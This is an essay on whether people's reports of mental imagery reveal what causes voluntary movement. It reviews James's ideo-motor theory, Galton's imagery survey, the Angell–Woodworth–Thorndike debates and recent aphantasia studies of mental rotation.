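# Whether reports of mental imagery reveal what determines a voluntary act

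## The question and the theory that made it matter

People can usually say something about what passed through their minds just before they acted on purpose, for example by moving a finger, saying a name or writing a word. Psychologists call such acts voluntary, as opposed to reflexes like a blink, and they call a person's account of their own present or very recent experience an introspective report. Much of what people report is mental imagery, which is experience resembling seeing, hearing or feeling something that is not affecting the senses at that moment. The reports often differ from person to person even when the acts are the same.

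Writing is a convenient case because two American psychologists described what they experienced when they did it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James reported that before writing a word he heard it in his mind, but neither saw the letters nor felt them in his hand. James Rowland Angell reported more kinds of imagery in *Elementary Features of Volition*, a chapter of his 1906 textbook. He briefly saw the written word in his mind, especially when the spelling was hard. He also often heard the letters as if someone were spelling them aloud, and remembered hand movements fairly constantly accompanied these images. Both men could write despite these differences, and another writer might do so while reporting no imagery beforehand.

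The sound of the word may have set James's hand moving, and some mixture of sight, sound and feeling may have done the same for Angell. Or a process that neither man could observe may have moved both men's hands, while the images merely accompanied it. The two reports are consistent with either explanation. The difference matters because a leading theory of voluntary action gives the image a central role in producing the act.

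### James's ideo-motor theory

Ideo-motor theory is the view that the idea of a movement, or of its sensed effects, causes the movement. The theory predates James. *A short history of ideo-motor action* (2004) traces it to two traditions, a British one in which such movements were reflexes of the brain, and an older German one in which the principle underlay all intentional behaviour. James brought the two together in his book, but psychologists then neglected the theory for decades under the influence of behaviourism, which rejected ideas as causes.

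For James, a voluntary act is one that the person foresees. Nobody can foresee a movement they have never made, any more than a sensation they have never had, so he concluded that the first performance of any movement must be involuntary. His example was a small child standing with him on a railway platform as an express train thundered through. The child started, blinked, turned pale, burst out crying and ran to James, who had no doubt that the boy was almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train.

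A movement leaves a memory of how it looked, sounded and felt. When the person later recalls that memory and wants what it depicts, the memory works as an anticipation and sets off the movement that produced it. James called the last mental event before a movement its "mental cue". In his sketch of the brain, each idea of a movement has its own process in the cortex, with its own path out towards the muscles. On this account, if the idea is right, the movement will be right, and nothing after the idea has to be conscious. Modern versions keep this outline. *Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?* describes two stages, in which people first learn which movements have which effects and later use that knowledge to plan and carry out actions.

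James argued that when people think of a movement without making it, another idea is always present and blocks it. He described lying in bed on a freezing morning, telling himself for an hour that he must get up, and then finding that he had got up without any decision. He had briefly stopped thinking of the warm bed and the cold room, so the idea of rising was unopposed and made him get up. He also offered a test that anyone can try, which is to imagine the feeling of crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger tingles but does not move, because the person is also thinking of its *not* moving. When a competing idea is strong enough to need overcoming, James allowed for an extra act of consent, which he called the fiat. He found no fiat in simple cases, such as picking a pin off the floor during a conversation.

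James's main opponents, including Wilhelm Wundt, held that people also feel the outgoing command to the muscles. Part of James's reply came from a patient who had no feeling in his arms but could still move them. Blindfolded, the man lifted three stone bottles, two weighing 250 grams and one, full of mercury, weighing 1,850 grams, and said they were all alike. If he could feel the strength of the command he was sending, he should have noticed that lifting the heavy bottle took a stronger one.

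The rest of the reply was introspective. James wrote that anyone who looks for the feeling of command finds only an image of how the limb will feel once it is moving. He concluded that an anticipatory image, sometimes with a fiat, is the only mental state that introspection can find before a voluntary act. He may well be right, but what introspection finds before an act need not be what produces it. James knew this and called the identity of the causes a question of fact for empirical evidence to settle, though he moved rather quickly between what introspection finds and what causes the act.

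### Resident and remote images

James sorted the images that might serve as cues into two kinds. Resident images are of how the moving part feels, through its muscles, tendons, joints and skin. Remote images are of the movement's effects on the eye, the ear or another sense. For a spoken word, the feeling in the tongue and lips is resident and the sound of the voice is remote.

James thought that either kind of image could be the cue, and that practice shifts people from one to the other. A beginner at shooting thinks about the position of the gun, while an expert thinks only about the target. As evidence he cited an experiment by Bowditch and Southard, in which Southard tried to touch a spot with a pencil point while his eyes were closed. Southard's average error was 12.37 mm when he had located the spot by sight, and 17.13 mm, even in the most favourable results, when he had located it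 by touch. James took this as evidence for the remote, visual cue. It could just as easily mean that the image made no difference and that eyes locate things better than fingers do.

Practice also makes reports of imagery harder to interpret. At one point in his chapter, James claims that when he wills to write "Peter" rather than "Paul", he thinks of certain finger sensations, certain letter sounds and a certain look on the paper immediately before the pen moves. About twenty pages later, he reports only the sound. His explanation is that in a practised act the real sensations follow so fast that they swamp any faint anticipation of them. That may be right, but then he cannot tell by looking inward whether he missed the hand images or never had them, even though he was an unusually good observer describing something he did every day.

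Angell accepted the two terms but doubted that resident and remote images can be separated as clearly in most people as James implied. He also extended the remote kind to thoughts further removed from the movement itself. For example, someone weighing a large investment thinks about markets and a bank balance, and may not think of signing the cheque that carries out the decision until the pen is nearly on the paper.

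Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, defend a present-day form of the theory and go further than James on this point. They argue that in most everyday activity people never experience the images that control their movements, because weak images below the level of awareness are enough. If the controlling image can be unconscious, a report of no image before acting cannot count against the theory, and a report of a vivid one counts for much less than James supposed, so evidence for the theory would have to come from somewhere other than reports.

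### Galton's breakfast table

James could not assume that other people's reports would match his own, because ten years earlier the English scientist Francis Galton had shown how much they vary. In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Galton asked people to think of a definite object, such as that morning's breakfast table, and consider the picture in their mind's eye. He asked whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were well defined at once, and whether the colours of the china, toast and mustard were distinct and natural.

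Galton published returns from 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and ranked them from the most vivid imagery to the least. The man at the top called his image "brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The man at the bottom recollected the table but did not see it. Today his report might be labelled aphantasia, the reported absence or near absence of voluntary visual imagery. Some men ranked just above him could still recall what they had seen in detail. One had only a dim image, yet he could list split herrings, broiled chickens, rather light marmalade and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers, and say where everyone had sat. Another could not visualise when awake, but he had drawn people and places from memory days or weeks after seeing them. Galton guessed that such men used some other mode of thought, chiefly connected with the sense of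 movement, in place of mental pictures.

The study became famous for Galton's conclusion that scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation, which he said was beyond doubt. Most of the men of science he first approached had protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery, and one objected that the "mind's eye" was only a figure of speech. But Galton's own data do not support his conclusion. The man in the middle of the ranking reported a fairly clear image, at least half as bright as the original. Galton also compared the men with 172 boys at Charterhouse School and judged the two groups "not very dissimilar". He admitted that the 100 men were not a fair sample, since some had replied because they had remarkable imagery to describe.

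Psychologists who later re-examined Galton's published returns found that at most seven of the 100 men could count as having no imagery. They also put Galton's questions to 35 professors of physics and chemistry and to 70 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. None of the professors reported a complete absence of imagery, 6% reported very weak imagery, and as a group they reported only slightly less vivid imagery than the students. On this reading, the likeliest explanation of Galton's mistake is that he formed his opinion from a few striking replies by eminent friends before most of the answers came in.

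People do differ in the imagery they report. In his chapter on imagination, James wrote that his own students had reported every variety Galton described, and he concluded that there are "imaginations, not 'The Imagination'". He also presented the French psychologist Alfred Binet's classification of people by whether they mostly use visual, auditory or motor imagery. A person's imagery type is their category in this classification, which later writers extended to include people who report mostly inner speech and people who report little or no imagery. Binet's best illustration is a conversation between the playwrights Legouvé and Scribe. Legouvé said that when he wrote a scene he heard it, whereas Scribe saw it. Scribe agreed, and said that as he wrote he was sitting in the middle of the theatre.

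Galton's evidence has two limits for this question. He asked about recalling a scene, and the way a person recalls breakfast may differ from the way they get a hand to move. People also have no shared scale for words like "dim" or "clear". The correspondent who objected to the "mind's eye" may have had a different inner experience from the men at the top of the list, or he may have had much the same experience and used the word "see" more strictly. Cross-examining people reassured Galton, but it mainly tests whether their accounts are consistent.

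### Three claims in one report

Suppose a writer says, "I heard the word in my head, and then I wrote it." The writer is claiming that the image occurred, that it came before the act, and that it determined the act. The writer may not notice making the third claim, since it is very easy to assume that what came before an act determined it.

The speaker is the best available witness to whether the image occurred, allowing for the trouble over words. It is harder for the speaker to say whether the image came before the act, because that means remembering the order of two events perhaps a fraction of a second apart. James's swamped hand images are a case where before and during are hard to tell apart.

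Even if a speaker is right about everything else, it does not follow that the image determined the act. Suppose that deciding to write "Peter" has two separate effects in the brain, an inner sound of the word and a movement of the hand, and that the sound always comes slightly earlier. The writer will hear the word before writing it every time. The report will be sincere and accurate about everything the writer can observe, but removing the sound would not change the writing. Collecting more reports would not expose the error, because the image and the act always occur together.

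A report that no image preceded an act also leaves open what produced the act. Laboratory psychologists were soon disputing whether some acts occur without any image beforehand. Comparing people does not settle the matter either. If one person imagines the sound of a word, another imagines how it looks, and both write it, then either each produces the same movement in a different way or neither image is necessary.

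### Selecting, starting and steering

"Determined" can mean several things, and much of the argument about images and acts goes wrong by confusing them. An image might select which act a person performs, such as saying "Peter" rather than "Paul". It might start the act, so that it happens now rather than in a minute or never. Or it might steer the act once it is under way, such as by keeping the pen on the line. James distinguished the first two. He wrote that anticipations of a movement's effects determine *what* the movement shall be, and he treated whether they also determine *that* it shall be as a further question.

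James cites patients of the German physician Adolf Strümpell who show that selecting, starting and steering a movement can fail separately. One was a boy whose only working senses were his right eye and his left ear. Told to raise his arm with his eyes shut and keep it up, he raised it without trouble. After a minute or two the arm began to tremble and sink, while he insisted that he could still hold it up. He had selected the right act and started it, but he could not steer it. When someone turned his hand over while his eyes were shut, he bent his little finger instead of his forefinger, which is a failure of selection. Another patient failed at starting and could not move the arm unless the eyes were open, however hard the patient tried. James warned that such cases vary enormously. Some patients without feeling in the hand could write whole sentences with their eyes closed.

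These cases show that sensation guides movement. They are not evidence about mental images, because shutting a patient's eyes takes away the sight of the arm without affecting any mental picture of it. James's further claim that remembered sensation also guides movement is an inference.

### Why the causal claim needs an intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to one suspected cause, made to see whether the act changes. It can show whether the imagery contributes to the act, which reports alone cannot do, however many there are. In the imaginary case where one decision produces both the inner sound and the handwriting, the writing would continue as before if an experimenter could silence the sound without changing the decision. This would show that the sound had not contributed to the writing. If the writing stopped, slowed down or went wrong, the sound had contributed, and the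 type of failure would help to show whether it had selected, started or guided the act.

James quotes an example from the German psychologist G. E. Müller. A person lifts a 3,000-gram weight several times and then, without warning, gets one of 500 grams. The arm flies up, sometimes hard enough to throw the contents of the container onto the table. The force of the lift matches the weight the person expected rather than the actual weight, so some kind of anticipation sets the strength of a movement. We can't tell from this example whether that anticipation is an image, in the sense of an experience the lifter could report, or an adjustment in the nervous system with no experience attached.

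Illness sometimes removes a person's mental imagery, which no experimenter could do. James retells a case that the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot published in 1883, of a merchant with an exceptional visual memory who suddenly lost his mental images. He had once added figures by picturing them in columns, and now he whispered the numbers to himself. He could still carry on his business, but his drawing collapsed. He had been a good draughtsman, yet when asked for a minaret he produced four crude lines. The case does not establish that images were dispensable for arithmetic and essential for drawing, because the merchant had also once spoken to his own reflection in a mirror, taking it for a stranger, so he had plainly lost more than images. Galton's respondent who drew people and places without being able to visualise them also casts doubt on the idea that drawing requires images. An illness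 like the merchant's changes several things at once, so it is not a proper intervention, which has to change only one.

Experimenters now try to manipulate the image more selectively. Bach and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined sequences of finger movements while holding their fingers still. On some trials, a picture of a finger pressing down appeared unexpectedly. People sometimes made the movement they were supposed to withhold when the picture matched what they were imagining, and they slipped less often than usual when it did not. This result concerns how a movement starts, and James would have predicted it for an idea that suddenly became stronger than its rivals. But the added strength came from a picture on a screen, and people may habitually copy a finger movement they see, whatever they are imagining.

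That worry applies to much of the modern evidence. *Ideomotor Action* describes the strong version of the theory, on which perceiving something related to a movement's learned outcome is enough to trigger the movement. Experimenters who test this version change a stimulus, and then have to argue that the stimulus had its effect through an idea. *The Case of Watson vs. James* denies that experiments which prime people with the effects of their actions support the theory at all. Shin, Choe and Kwon (2023) defend the theory in *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory*, but even they judged the earlier evidence too weak to rule out the alternatives.

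## What trained observers reported just before moving

Early in the twentieth century, several American psychologists tried to test James's theory by asking people to make a movement and then say what had been in their minds just before it. Robert Woodworth and Edward Thorndike, both at Columbia University, concluded that people sometimes move on purpose with no relevant image or sensation in mind. Angell concluded in his 1911 paper *Imageless Thought* that they never do. Both camps included people with years of practice at introspection, so neither could dismiss the other's reports as beginners' mistakes.

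Angell defended a weaker claim than James's theory. James expected an anticipatory image of the movement or its effects, whereas Angell insisted only on "sensory or imaginal material of some kind" at the outset. Someone who looked at her finger and then bent it would fit Angell's claim even if she had imagined nothing.

Reports of *no* image have a logical advantage over reports of an image. An image that comes before an act, such as the inner sound of the word "Peter", may or may not have caused it. But a single genuine case of a voluntary act without an image would show that such acts don't always need one. However, observers can only say that they noticed no image, and they might have missed a faint or very brief one.

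### Woodworth's blank reports

In a 1906 study, Woodworth told people which movement to make and afterwards asked them what had been in their minds just before they made it. Angell acknowledged that some of them detected no imagery when they carried out the movement.

Those blank reports count against James, who expected an image. Angell could still accept a blank report if the person was aware of a sensation at the time, so the real dispute between the two camps was over cases with neither an image nor a relevant sensation.

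Woodworth also found that when people did have images, the images often misrepresented the movement they then made. In some ways this is a bigger problem for James than the reports of no imagery, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that an image was absent. On James's theory, an image selects a movement by depicting it. If the image is wrong and the person makes the right movement anyway, something other than the image's content must have selected the movement.

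Rowe, a psychologist, replied to the critics in 1910 that an image can be "inadequate" as a picture of a movement and still set it off, provided that practice has linked the two. This is plausible, since the word "jump" neither looks nor feels like jumping, yet people can jump on hearing it. But accepting it means giving up much of James's theory. If any image will do after enough practice, the content of the image explains very little about which movement follows, because habit already explains it.

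### What the instruction had already done

Angell thought Woodworth's method had a crucial defect. The experimenter told people which movement to make, and they made it a little later. In his view, hearing the instruction was the sensory cue. It put the nervous system into what Woodworth called a "set", a state of readiness for that movement, and after that the person needed no further image. Finding no image just before the movement therefore doesn't show that sensation played no part.

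This is a good objection, but Angell concedes a lot by making it. James's mental cue was the last mental event before the movement. Angell moves the cue back to a sentence the person heard some time earlier, and fills the gap with a state of the nervous system that the person may not experience. If he is right, someone can move on purpose without any image or sensation of the movement just beforehand, which is most of what Woodworth wanted to establish.

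Angell used this objection only against the reports he disliked, but it also applies to the people who did report images, because they had heard instructions too. If the instruction was enough to produce the movement when people found no image, it may well have been enough when they did find one, and their images may have contributed nothing.

Letting people choose their own movements would remove the spoken instruction, but the difficulty would probably remain. Someone who decides to bend a finger and does so two seconds later could be acting on a set that the decision produced. An image at the moment of deciding might help determine the movement, or the decision might have produced both the image and the set.

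Angell had taken part in a long series of experiments on the experience of moving. He wrote that neither he nor the many students who served as subjects had found a "scintilla of real evidence" for a voluntary movement without sensory or imaginal supervision, though his paper gives no counts. He also described people whose control of their writing depended markedly on the sound of the pen, which a writer would normally consider an annoyance. He suggested that some of the experiences Woodworth had set aside as irrelevant might have a similar unsuspected use.

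That is a fair warning against dismissing a sensation because it seems irrelevant. It also raises a problem for anyone who relies on introspection, because the writers could hear the pen but could not tell that the sound mattered. If observers can overlook the importance of a real sound, they can presumably also overrate the importance of a mental image.

### Learning to move an ear

Angell also complained that the Columbia experiments mostly used habitual movements, which need only a slight cue. If imagery matters anywhere, it should matter when a person is first learning a movement. Both sides looked for support in an experiment J. H. Bair published in 1901.

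Most people can't move their ears at will. Bair made the ear muscle contract with an electric current, so that his subjects could feel the movement without making it. Feeling the movement didn't enable them to repeat it, although on James's theory it should have given them the idea they needed to do so. They gained control instead by tensing neighbouring muscles together with the ear muscle and gradually learning to leave the others out.

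Some critics of the classical theory treated Bair's work as support for control by pure thought. Angell, however, thought it "perfectly obvious" from the same experiments that Bair's subjects had repeatedly needed sensations in order to gain control. The results count against a simple version of James, because knowing how moving the ear felt was not enough to move it. But sensations may still have been necessary for learning the movement, and if so, pure thought was not enough either. A defender of James could also argue that an ear feels different when a current moves it than when its owner does, so the subjects had learned the wrong idea of the movement.

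The critics cited a similar case in which people tried to gain control over their toe muscles. Angell pointed out that these learners looked at the foot or attended to sensations from it. This answers the claim that sensation was absent, but because looking at a foot is different from imagining it, it doesn't show that the learners needed an image.

Around 1930, Thorndike tested whether repetition alone produces learning by asking blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) reports that people who heard nothing about their lines did not usually become more consistent, while those who learned the actual length of each line improved. Everyone could feel their arm move on every stroke, but that feeling did not teach them much by itself. This result is compatible with James's view, since the length of a line is one of the remote effects of drawing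 it. It is harder to reconcile with the view that remembering how a movement felt is enough to get it right next time.

### Thorndike's arguments and the replies

Thorndike argued against the classical theory in *The mental antecedents of voluntary movements* (1907). The arguments that Angell answered are useful because they concern whether images could determine a voluntary movement even when people have them, so none of them depends on an observer failing to find an image.

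Thorndike and Angell disagreed about decisions not to move. People making such decisions often imagine how the movement would feel or what it would bring about. Thorndike inferred that these images are irrelevant to producing the movement, since they are present when no movement follows. Angell thought the case supported his own view, because a person has to have a movement in mind to hold it back, and the image identifies which movement that is.

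Angell is right that the image plays a part in selecting a movement, but Thorndike's case shows that the image doesn't determine whether the movement starts. James's answer was that a competing idea can block the idea of the movement. This is hard to test by introspection, because a theorist can always suppose that a competing idea was present when the movement fails to occur and absent when it occurs.

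Thorndike's second argument concerned eye movements in reading. People think they can will their eyes to glide smoothly along a line of print, but the eyes move in jerks. Nobody has felt the smooth movement, so nobody can remember how it feels, and an image of that feeling can't be what moves the eyes. Angell accepted that we can't have images of sensations we have never had. But he replied that eye movements involve many reflexes, so the feeling of the eye muscles may matter little. He added that the argument only works against someone who thinks every cue is kinaesthetic, or based on how the movement feels, because others could say that the sight of the print is the cue.

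This reply is sound, but it makes Angell's position very hard to refute. If the cue can be an image or a sensation, in any of the senses, and need not resemble the movement, then observers will nearly always have one to report, because a waking person is hardly ever without sensations. The reply doesn't address the interesting question of whether a particular sensation or image made any difference.

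Another objection was that in speech, handwriting or playing an instrument, the movements follow one another too quickly for the person to form an image of each. Angell replied that he could not find any psychologist who claimed that every movement needs its own image, and that James had said a single cue can release a whole series once practice has joined the movements together. He also reported that some people in his laboratory could form images much faster than they could make the corresponding movements.

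The second answer shows at most that some people have time for the images, not that they form them when they talk or play. The first answer is better, but it means that most individual movements in a practised sequence occur without an image of their own. A pianist's fourth note would follow from the earlier notes and from habit. The theory would then be about how people begin sequences, and it would explain much less about how they carry them out.

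Thorndike returned to the subject in his 1912 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, published the following year. According to Hearst, he ridiculed the notion that the idea of a response could produce the response, and compared it to magic or superstition. Thinking of a sneeze doesn't make anyone sneeze, and thinking "Wake up!" doesn't lead directly to getting out of bed.

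James's defenders can answer both examples. A sneeze is a reflex, and James was explaining voluntary acts. "Wake up!" is a verbal command, which differs from an unopposed idea of rising, and in James's own story about the cold morning he spent an hour telling himself to get up, without success. Still, the sneeze exposes a gap in his theory. Most people have sneezed thousands of times and remember well what it is like, so they have everything that James said an idea of movement is made from. If the idea of bending a finger can move the finger but the idea of sneezing can't produce a sneeze, the theory needs to explain the difference. Saying that ideas can produce only voluntary movements doesn't help, because that is what the theory was supposed to explain.

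Thorndike preferred to explain such cases by habit. His law of effect, which grew out of his experiments with animals, holds that when an act in some situation has a satisfying result, the connection between the situation and the act becomes stronger. The person need not expect the result or picture it. Hearst stresses that the satisfaction was not part of the association. It only strengthened the connection, and the person came to feel like doing that thing in that situation. On this view, the idea of getting up can precede getting up without causing it, because both can be habitual responses to the same cold bedroom.

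Thorndike eventually tested the claim that people need not know what is shaping their choices. He showed people two cards and asked which had the longer lines. The lines were the same length, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot on it. He excluded everyone who caught on to the blot. The rest insisted that they were judging only by length, yet their scores improved greatly, which was possible only if they were responding to the blot. Because Thorndike controlled what people learned from, he could check their reports against it. The result is less decisive than it looks because it is difficult to establish that someone never noticed the blot, and Hearst notes that researchers now seriously question whether people learn without awareness in many experiments of this kind.

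### The same argument over thinking

Angell saw the dispute about movement as part of a larger one over whether conscious thought can occur without images or sensations. If such "imageless thought" doesn't exist, it can't control a movement. Many of the reports of it came from the Würzburg school, a group of psychologists who had people carry out mental tasks and then describe what went through their minds. Its members included Watt, Messer, Karl Bühler and Narziss Ach.

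Ach's 1905 book on the will is the closest of these to the problem of movement. He described a state he called awareness, in which people know what they are about to do, or what something means, without an image that carries the knowledge. Much of his work concerned responses that people had agreed on beforehand. For example, someone who sees a 6 and a 2 will say "eight" if they have agreed to add and "four" if they have agreed to subtract, without having to repeat the instruction mentally when the digits appear. Ach held that the instruction leaves a "determining tendency", which directs the response without being conscious at the time.

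This tendency looks much like the set that Angell used to explain away Woodworth's blank reports. Both men thought an earlier instruction could determine a later act. They disagreed about whether, between the instruction and the act, a person could also have conscious knowledge of the task without any image or sensation. That disagreement may matter less for explaining the act than they supposed.

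Edward Titchener, a psychologist at Cornell University, was the most systematic critic of the Würzburg results. Angell reports that after running his own experiments and reading the German ones, Titchener remained unconvinced that thinking involved anything sensations and images couldn't account for. He accused the Würzburg researchers of the "stimulus error", which is to describe the thing one is thinking about instead of the experience of thinking about it. Someone who says "I realised that the number was even" has described the number but not what the realisation was like. Wilhelm Wundt blamed the imageless reports on bad observation and false assumptions.

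Titchener had many mental images. He wrote that he saw meaning itself as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into some dark, soft material. It is understandable that he doubted people who said they thought without images, and that they doubted the scoop played any part in his thinking.

Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. The British philosopher G. F. Stout had written that "an imageless thought is no absurdity", and Angell took him to mean that there are whole moments of thinking with no image or sensation in them. Stout replied that he meant that someone who understands a word experiences both its sound and a grasp of its meaning, and that the grasp is not itself a sound or a picture. He did not claim that the grasp occurs alone. Angell agreed with him and doubted that any reputable psychologist would disagree, yet defenders of imageless thought went on quoting Stout as an ally.

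Other supposed supporters of imageless thought meant different things by it. In his earlier writings, Binet had said that thought may be unconscious and may need words or images to become definitely conscious, which is a claim about what lies outside experience. G. H. Betts, a psychologist influenced by Woodworth and Thorndike, reported imageless thinking but left verbal imagery out of the discussion, so a person silently talking through a problem could count as thinking without images.

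After these corrections, Angell was left with only a few people, chiefly Woodworth and Bühler, who clearly claimed that they or their observers had moments of thought without any important sensation or image. Woodworth insisted that these were among the clearest moments of consciousness, which ruled out the compromise of calling the thinking unconscious.

### Different minds or faulty introspection

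Angell could think of two explanations for the disagreement. People might have two radically different kinds of mind, one of which thinks without images, or one side might be introspecting badly. He chose the second explanation as "the lesser of two evils", but conceded that the number of people reporting imageless thought was becoming suspiciously large for that explanation.

Angell suggested some ways observers might go wrong. People who look for pictures may miss inner speech, especially the slight movements of silently pronouncing a word. They may overlook images that are very sketchy or that practice has compressed. Or they may be relying on bodily sensations, so they search for an image and correctly find none. Angell said that his own thinking often used verbal imagery so abbreviated that he almost missed it.

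Angell drew the most revealing of these possibilities from his own experience. In some kinds of reflection, he could describe hardly anything except a feeling of expectant strain and a keen sense of where the thought was about to go. He said this was the nearest he came to what his opponents described, and he classified it as an awareness of bodily attitude. Woodworth might have had the same experience and classified it as imageless thought, treating the strain as irrelevant. The two men would then have disagreed completely in their reports even though they had felt the same thing.

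Angell also complained that the defenders of imageless thought could describe it only in negatives, as not visual, auditory or tactile. It reminded him of the smile that remains after the Cheshire cat has gone. His complaint is reasonable, because a purely negative description gives another observer little to look for. But images are easy to describe partly because we can borrow the words we use for things we see and hear. We have no such words to borrow for suddenly knowing what we are about to say, so descriptions of it would be awkward whether or not the experience was real.

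His main argument against there being two kinds of mind was that this would be extravagant. Members of a species usually differ in how far they develop the same parts, and he compared a mind with an extra kind of thought to a race of men with six fingers on each hand or two noses. He could find no separate function for imageless thought, because people who claimed to have it did not reason noticeably better or worse than people who thought with images. It also seemed to occur inconsistently, since the same person might think without images on one occasion and with them on another, similar one.

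Those objections are much weaker against an explanation that Angell himself reports. Woodworth had suggested that all thinking probably originates in meanings, and that people with more excitable sensory processes also get images, which he called "by-play". On this view everyone shares one basic kind of thinking, and people differ in how much imagery comes with it, which is the kind of variation Galton had already found. If the images contribute nothing to the reasoning, we should expect people to reason equally well with and without them, and we should expect imagery to come and go.

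Angell was therefore wrong to say that, once unconscious thought was excluded, the only options were two kinds of mind or bad introspection, but this doesn't show that Woodworth was right. His hypothesis predicts much the same reports as the hypothesis that everyone thinks in images and some people fail to notice the fainter ones. If that were so, we should also expect those people to reason as well as everyone else and to report images on some occasions but not others.

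More training could not easily settle the disagreement. If an observer reports images after a month of practice, the training may have taught her to notice what was always there, or to form images when she looks for them, which is easy to do. If she still reports none, one side will call her a reliable observer and the other will say she needs more practice. The reports of Angell's students in Chicago supported his view, and those of many of Woodworth's subjects supported Woodworth's. That pattern could come from better observation in one laboratory, or from observers learning what their laboratory called an image.

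Angell and Woodworth were also each prepared to discount contrary reports. Angell said the literature consisted largely of "It is!" and "It isn't!" He said he would abandon his theory if competent observers came close to unanimity against it. But he also said that he had never experienced a meaning without an image and that such a thing seemed to him impossible, and he called an image without any meaning ridiculous. By Angell's account, Woodworth would accept only appeals to fact and was perfectly certain about the facts of his own case.

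Evidence from outside introspection did little to help either side. Woodworth pointed out that only a small part of the brain's cortex is sensory, and inferred that the rest might support experiences that are not sensory either. Angell replied that the other regions mostly connect the sensory areas with one another and with the areas that control the muscles, so activity from the senses reaches them anyway. He admitted, however, that such speculation was of very doubtful value to either side. He also argued from evolution that animals first moved in response to sensations, and that memory became useful by guiding those movements, so it would be strange for a thought with no connection to the senses to control the muscles. This argument bears much more on how voluntary movement originated than on whether a person today needs an image to bend a finger.

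Angell said a "more crucial experiment" was missing and, without one, proposed to wait while results accumulated. Waiting would not have helped if the results were only more reports. Someone had to find a consequence of having an image, or of lacking one, that did not depend on the observer's own account.

Angell was more confident about movement than about thinking, and he never accepted that pure thought could move a muscle. But he eventually allowed one kind of imageless thought, which was subconscious and therefore mainly a matter for brain physiology. He added that even this kind would involve imagery if it became conscious. Introspective reports can't test that claim, because it concerns what people would experience if they became conscious of a thought that is in fact subconscious. And if a brain process that nobody experiences can serve the same function as a thought, then Woodworth's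 blank reports may have been accurate, and so may the reports of people who pictured their finger bending before they bent it.

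## People who report different imagery and perform alike

If mental images help people act, people who have them should do some things better or faster than people who don't, or at least differently. Psychologists can look for such differences without deciding whose introspection is more accurate, by sorting people according to the imagery they report, giving everyone the same task and comparing the results.

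In 1909, G. H. Betts asked people to rate how vividly they could call up sights, sounds, touches, movements and other sensations. People who rated their images as vivid in one sense tended to do so in the others, so few fitted neatly into one of Binet's types. Betts also concluded that images contributed much less to thinking than psychologists generally supposed.

Three years later Mabel Fernald, who had studied at Chicago, where Angell taught, published a study of whether performance could reveal a person's imagery type. In one test of the time, people memorised a square of letters and then recited it in an unusual order, such as backwards. Someone with a real mental picture of the square should be able to read the letters off in any direction. But people who reported strong visual imagery could not do this as easily as they could have from paper, and people who remembered the letters as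 sounds could work out the answer too. Fernald concluded that test scores could not replace asking people what they had experienced, even though the tests were meant to avoid relying on what people said.

### Turning shapes in the mind

Many modern comparisons involve people with aphantasia, and mental rotation is a common task. In the version that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971, people see two figures built from cubes, one turned relative to the other, and decide whether the shapes are identical. Response times usually rise linearly with the angle between the figures. Turning a physical model twice as far at a steady speed also takes twice as long, so many psychologists took this pattern as a sign that people rotate a picture in their minds.

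*Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010) describes a patient, MX, who abruptly lost the ability to form visual images. The loss followed a procedure to widen the arteries of his heart (Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues, 2022, *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*). MX rated himself as having almost no visual imagery, yet he performed normally on standard tests of perception, visual memory and even visual imagery.

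MX judged the cube figures as accurately as the comparison group, but his response times did not rise steadily with the angle of rotation as theirs did. He said that he had tried to match individual cubes and angles on the screen. The times fit this account, since someone who compares two figures piece by piece need not take longer when one is rotated further. This is a rare case in which an independent measurement supports a person's report of how he did something. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test several years later and found the same pattern, and MX still had no images.

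MX, by then 71, and 11 other men later did a different version of the task. One of the letters F, L, P and R appeared for half a second, either upright or tilted by up to 150 degrees, and the men had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. MX was again as accurate as the others, but this time his response times rose with the angle in the usual way. Recordings of his brain's electrical activity resembled the other men's for normal letters, but not for reversed ones.

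The difference may lie in what the men could see while they were deciding. The cube figures stayed on the screen until MX answered, so he could keep comparing them, but the letter vanished and he had to work from memory. Perhaps he used his piecemeal method when he could and resorted to some kind of rotation otherwise, though he did not experience what he was rotating as a picture.

MX's results on the letters suggest that rising response times are not a reliable sign of an experienced image. His results on both tasks also show that one person without images can use different methods for two versions of nearly the same problem, so knowing someone's imagery type may not tell us how they did a particular task. But MX is a single patient who had used visual images for most of his life before he lost them. Someone who never had any might do these tasks differently.

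### Lifelong aphantasia

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), in which people picture 16 things and rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal sight). Totals run from 16 to 80, and a person who scores 16 has reported no image for any item.

Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical*, compared 20 people who had never had visual imagery with 20 who had it. Participants remembered words, patterns and the order in which boxes changed colour, solved a planning puzzle, and did a mental rotation task. They found group differences in speed but not in accuracy. On the planning puzzle, the people with aphantasia became slower than the comparison group as the number of moves they had to hold in their heads increased. On mental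 rotation, only those with the lowest possible VVIQ score were slower.

The researchers had told everyone not to gesture with their hands or heads, because gestures help people solve spatial puzzles. The instruction was sensible, but it removed an aid people have in everyday life. Someone who can't picture a turning shape can still turn a hand in the air, and might do so more often than other people.

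With only 20 people in each group, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. If the groups truly differed by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three.

Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia linked to differences*, tested a large group with aphantasia on block figures and drawings of a manikin. On both tasks, the people with aphantasia responded more slowly than the controls but made fewer mistakes. In both groups, response times and errors rose steadily with the angle of rotation, unlike MX's response times for the cube figures.

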